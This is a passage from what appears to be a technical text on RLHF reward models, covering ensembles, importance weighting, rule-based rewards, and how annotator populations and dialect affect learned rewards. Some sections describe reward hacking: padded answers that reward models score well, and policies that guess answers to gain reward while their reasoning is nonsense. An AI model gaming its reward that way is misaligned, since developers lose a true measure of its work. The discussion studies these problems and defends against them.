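| 0.03 | 20 | 72.2% |

All of these win rates exceed standard PPO's 64.4%, but the win rate does not rise as the weighting gets stronger. Stronger weights also increase variance, which may hide some benefit. Still, the language-model results are weak evidence for importance weighting. They are better evidence for moving the reference policy, perhaps along with retraining the reward model.

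A toy problem supports the weights more directly. The policy chose a point on a plane, and the reward model was a network with four hidden units, too small to represent the true reward. With the full weights, the method came close to the best possible reward in three rounds, while standard PPO stagnated. The theory may therefore be right even though the correction is too noisy to apply at full strength to long answers.

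### What an ensemble of reward models can detect

Another defence is to train several reward models and average their scores. If only one of five models gives padded answers a reward of 2 and the others correctly give them −1, the average is −0.4, so training no longer favours them. If all five give them a reward of 2, averaging changes nothing, and comparing the models' scores reveals no disagreement, so the earlier test for underspecification doesn't help either.

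Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, make this distinction precise. For $J$ reward models whose errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$,

$$\text{variance of the average error} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1 + (J-1)\rho}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho).$$

With four models and $\rho = 0.9$, the variance of the average error is 93% of a single model's, but the expected disagreement is only 7.5% of $\sigma^2$. An ensemble can therefore look reliable because its members make the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab prove that it is impossible to detect this shared error from the scores alone, since the same scores would arise if the padded answers really were good. Detecting it requires outside evidence, such as human judgements or an exact check.

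Real reward models share much of their error. In one test, four models reduced the variance of the error only as much as about 1.5 independent models would. Eisenstein and colleagues had earlier found that ensembles work better when their members already differ before reward-model training, but some errors remain common to every member.

In another test, Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. At least one answer was correct for 37% of the problems. Choosing by the average of the five models' scores gave a correct answer for 10% of the 120 problems, 2.8 percentage points more than single models achieved on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). More elaborate ways of combining the scores did not clearly improve on a simple average. The answers came from a very small language model that was right only 3% of the time, so larger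 models may give different results.

### Fresh comparisons and checkable rewards

Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes addresses the problem more directly, because people then judge the kinds of answer the policy now gives. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI recommend this and use their formula to estimate the benefit. Splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score, assuming that the constants stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in each round sum to $d$.

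Meta trained its Llama 3 models in several rounds. According to Ackermann and colleagues, each round included sampling new answers, labelling pairs of them with a reward model, and training with DPO. Sampling new answers keeps the comparisons close to the current policy, but if the same reward model labels every round, its errors remain.

For tasks with checkable answers, developers can replace the learned reward with a rule. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) surveys both approaches. Rules can check whether an answer is correct or follows a required format, while learned reward models can also score qualities that are hard to define, such as helpfulness. The survey links the limits of learned rewards to the enormous number of possible texts. As training changes the policy, the reward model has to score texts increasingly unlike its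 training examples, and small changes in wording can change the score a lot.

A rule that compares a final number with the known solution does not become less accurate under covariate shift, because it does not depend on the rest of the answer. It can still be the wrong reward. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a policy that guesses gets full reward a quarter of the time, even if its written reasoning is nonsense. Scoring each step could catch this, but where no rule can check the steps, the developer needs a learned reward model again.

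## How the training population's makeup shapes the model

A learned reward depends on who judged its training data. These judges are never a perfect sample of the system's future users, and a misspecified model usually makes its largest errors on the groups with the fewest training examples.

Suppose 90% of the training examples come from group A, for whom the correct output is 0, and 10% come from group B, for whom it is 1. A model that must give everyone the same output can't be right for both. The output with the lowest average squared error is 0.1.

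| Output | Error, group A | Error, group B | Average, training mix | Average, equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The error in group B is 81 times the error in group A. If training minimised absolute error instead, the best output would be 0 and all of the error would be in group B.

Rarity in the training data doesn't harm a group if the same rule suits everyone, because the common group's examples also help the model learn the rule for the rare group. If the groups need different rules, a model that can tell them apart can still be right for both, given enough examples of each, but there are often too few from the rare group. Hatt and colleagues cite a review that found women were largely underrepresented in HIV trials, so a treatment policy learned from those trials may work poorly for women.

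### Three problems called bias

Besides its statistical meaning, "bias" can refer to larger errors for one group, as in this example. It can also mean that a model accurately reproduces unfair past decisions or presents a majority's view as everyone's.

A well-known case of a model reproducing past decisions comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that health systems used to find patients who needed extra help. The algorithm scored patients' risk by predicting their health costs, as a stand-in for need. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. They estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help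 from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Better cost predictions would not have solved this. Suppose a health system spends $1,000 per unit of illness on White patients and $800 on Black patients. Even with perfect predictions, a Black patient must be 25% sicker than a White patient to get the same score.

### How optimisation sharpens a majority

If 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the Bradley-Terry model gives A a reward $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ higher. RLHF with penalty strength $\beta$, starting from a reference that gives both answers equally often, then sets the odds of A to

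$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The table shows how often the trained policy gives A for majorities of different sizes.

| People who prefer A | Reward gap | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |

With $\beta = 1$, the policy reproduces the split in opinion. With $\beta = 0.1$, it almost never gives B, the answer 30% of people prefer, even though the reward model exactly matches the share of people who prefer each answer.

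Whether sharpening is harmful depends on why people disagree. If A is factually correct and the 30% were mistaken, sharpening removes their mistakes. If people have different tastes and the policy can't tell who is asking, always giving A satisfies 70% of users but never the other 30%, while giving A 70% of the time at random would satisfy only 58% on average.

### Whose opinions the models match

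In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared nine early language models' answers to 1,498 survey questions with Americans' answers. They measured how far the probabilities a model gave to the options would have to move along the answer scale to match people's responses. They converted this distance to a score, where 1 means a perfect match.

OpenAI's davinci, trained only on internet text, scored 0.772 for how well its opinions matched those of very conservative people and 0.774 for liberals. The later text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had also tuned with human feedback, scored 0.661 and 0.721, a larger drop for the very conservative. Models tuned with feedback generally moved towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. Text-davinci-003 also put approval of Joe Biden above 99%. Sharpening could produce such a figure, but the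 experiment did not separate its effect from that of the annotators' own opinions.

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) found that reward models, by contrast, best matched Southerners with less formal education. Elle converted the scores of seven open reward models into probabilities over survey answers. The models largely agreed on which groups they matched best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of this agreement between models may come from the method, because a reward model that scores all the options about equally produces a nearly even spread of answers, which best matches whichever group is most divided. Elle collected most of the data in 2024, so newer reward models may differ.

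A larger study suggests that language models vary much less than people do. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among answers to everyday chatbot questions. The answers differed in whether they reflected secular or traditional values, and in whether they favored self-expression or economic and physical security. People's choices varied widely within every country. Answers in English from 21 language models were almost all secular and self-expressive, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

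### African American English

Researchers can test for dialect bias by rewording a text without changing its meaning. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used rules to translate 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, into African American English. They checked whether 17 reward models still gave the better answer a higher score. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 12 models. When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model scored a refusal highest in mainstream English but an answer containing a PIN highest after translation. All 17 models also gave mainstream replies higher scores than African American English ones, even when the prompt was in African American English.

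The translations may have exaggerated these effects. Speakers of the dialect had earlier rated text produced by some of the rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 human-written texts, mostly tweets, against mainstream versions. Nine models scored the African American English versions significantly higher, and six scored them significantly lower. But those texts had no prompts, unlike the inputs that reward models normally receive.

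*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) translated only the question and left the answer unchanged. Eight of ten reward models had a significant average preference for one dialect, but the effects were small and their direction depended on the task. Scores were higher for algorithm problems when the question was in standard English, and for logic and planning when it was in African American English. The milder results may mean that reward models penalise answers written in African American English more than questions written in it.

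Language models still do worse on questions in African American English. In Elle's tests, their accuracy fell by 3.1 percentage points, compared with at most 1.2 points when Elle added random typing errors or translated the questions into other languages. On average, base models also gave each correct token about 57% as much probability in the dialect as in standard English. Feeding the models single characters instead of word pieces did not consistently reduce the accuracy gap, so the way models split words does not fully explain it.

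In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), all six models tested gave standard English continuations a higher probability, even after text in African American English. Some models adapted to the dialect better than others in a multiple-choice version of the test, where Gemma-3 chose the African American English continuation 63% of the time, while Phi-4 chose the standard one 60% of the time.

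*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that models judged the writers of African American English tweets more harshly when comparing them directly with writers of standard English than when rating each tweet alone. This matters for developers who use a language model to label training data, because preference labels usually come from direct comparisons.

### Values inherited from pretraining

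The training population includes both the annotators and the people who wrote the pretraining text. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text, and the reward model retains some of what the language model learned.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten leading reward models to score single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about love and relationships. The underlying language models already differed in this way before any reward training.

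Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same data with the same settings to test whether human comparisons would remove the difference. The gap narrowed early in training, then stabilised. Largely overcoming it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. There was also a large gap between two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because their training method preserved more of the original language model.

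A likely explanation is that few comparisons in the data concern these values, so training barely changes the related scores. Single-word answers are a narrow test, though, and the differences may matter less in ordinary replies.

### Who the annotators are

Little is known about the people who label data for commercial models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that professional workforces label data for the most popular language models, and lists the workers' demographics and how these affect the model among the open questions. Public datasets can depend on few people. Zhang and colleagues report that one widely used set of 169,352 comparisons came from 115 annotators, an average of nearly 1,500 each.

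Developers may also choose annotators who agree with them. For InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, OpenAI tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). The researchers described the process as aligning the model to their own preferences. Such a test can screen out careful workers with different values as well as careless ones.

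The choice of annotators measurably affects the model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected 27,375 ratings of chatbot answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. They then trained seven language models on equal amounts of data from different groups. Training on women's ratings produced answers about 3 percentage points less toxic than training on men's. Models trained on White or liberal participants' ratings scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on Black or conservative participants' ratings. However, these scores came from GPT-4o-mini, whose standard of toxicity or emotional awareness may be closer to one group's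 than another's.

Some labels may not express a real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that people often answer questions on which they have no settled opinion. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts. Such filtering may remove noise, but it also changes whose opinions the model learns if inconsistency is more common in some groups.

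### What more data would and would not fix

| Cause of the harm | Would more data help? | Would a richer model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples from a group | Yes, if they come from that group | Not by itself |
| A model class too small to fit every group | No | Yes, if the inputs distinguish the groups |
| Inputs that omit what distinguishes the groups | No | No |
| Labels that reflect prejudice or measure the wrong thing | No, unless the new labels are better | No |
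| Real disagreement | It would only measure the disagreement more precisely | It could represent each view but not choose between them |

A loss of accuracy can have several causes at once. Mire and colleagues found that African American English was underrepresented in preference datasets, which may explain part of the loss, and more examples could help with that part. But people who don't speak the dialect often perceive it as offensive, and adding more of their labels would reinforce the prejudice. Mire and colleagues also warn that later training can hide racial biases learned in pretraining without removing them.

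### Training for the worst-off group

A developer can minimise the error of the group with the highest error instead of the average error. In the opening example, this changes the output from 0.1 to 0.5 and cuts group B's error from 0.81 to 0.25. The average error in the training mix rises from 0.09 to 0.25, and almost everyone in that mix is worse off.

When a policy is trained to maximize the satisfaction of the least satisfied group, the result can depend heavily on which groups the developer defines. Suppose 70% of people want answer A and the rest want B. The policy gives each answer half the time, so it satisfies 50% of users, whereas always giving A would satisfy 70%. If the developer adds a group of 1% who want a third answer, the policy must give each answer a third of the time, and it satisfies only 33%.

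Hatt and colleagues assume a limit on how uneven selection into the training data can be, then optimise the policy for the worst case within that limit. Their method resembles the earlier ones for samples selected on hidden traits and doesn't require defining groups. In tests on simulated data and a clinical trial, it generalised better than standard policy learning.

Like importance weighting, training for the worst-off group has little effect on a network that fits every training example exactly.

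### Adapting to groups or individuals

If the model in the opening example took each person's group as an input, it could output 0 for group A and 1 for group B without error. Real groups are much less uniform. In Ali and colleagues' data, agreement about toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

Defining groups in more detail helps somewhat. In *DVMap*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) argue that national labels hide differences within countries. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict people's values from several demographic traits at once, using 56,152 examples from the World Values Survey and keeping only respondents whose values were consistent with those of others with identical demographics. In tests on other demographic groups, the model reached 48.6% accuracy, compared with 45.1% for DeepSeek-v3.2.

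Describing the group in the prompt takes fewer resources but is less effective. Santurkar and colleagues found that it modestly improved most language models. Elle tried three ways of doing it with reward models, and most of the models matched the target group better without any description. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, explicitly stating a writer's dialect increased bias in every model.

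Learning from each person's own choices avoids treating a group as if all its members agreed, and some methods for hidden context need only a few comparisons per person. But the system must collect and store information about people's values. Mire and colleagues warn that models which better understand African American English could increase surveillance of its speakers. Those speakers may also not want a chatbot to imitate them. In one study that Mire and colleagues cite, speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Santurkar and colleagues are concerned that models adapted to a group could create echo chambers and increase polarisation.

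### Recruiting more widely and keeping disagreement

A more diverse group of annotators helps only if the answers they compare also differ. Zhang and colleagues found that when a model independently wrote four answers to a question, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time. They then tried to train models to favour particular values using PRISM, a dataset built with 1,500 annotators and answers from 21 language models. Four common training methods all failed because the answers were too similar.

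Asking one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%. Models fine-tuned on these answers beat the original models in about 70–90% of comparisons, up from close to half. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers in training and judged the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn different values from such data, but not that users would be more satisfied.

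Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries, paying them $28 to $90 an hour. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions vary on the same question.

Developers also have to decide what to do when annotators disagree. Ali and colleagues found some disagreement on 85% of the answers in their study. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, compared with 0.158 for training on the majority's rating and 0.039 for training only on answers where everyone agreed. The extra training examples that come from using every rating do not explain the whole difference, because averaging the ratings into one label per answer still reduced toxicity by 0.229.

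A model can become less toxic without representing minority opinions better. Even if 70% of a perfectly representative sample preferred A, RLHF with $\beta = 0.1$ would still produce a policy that gives A 99.98% of the time. To give the other 30% their preferred answer more often, the developer would have to optimise less strongly, use a different objective or let the policy adapt to the user.
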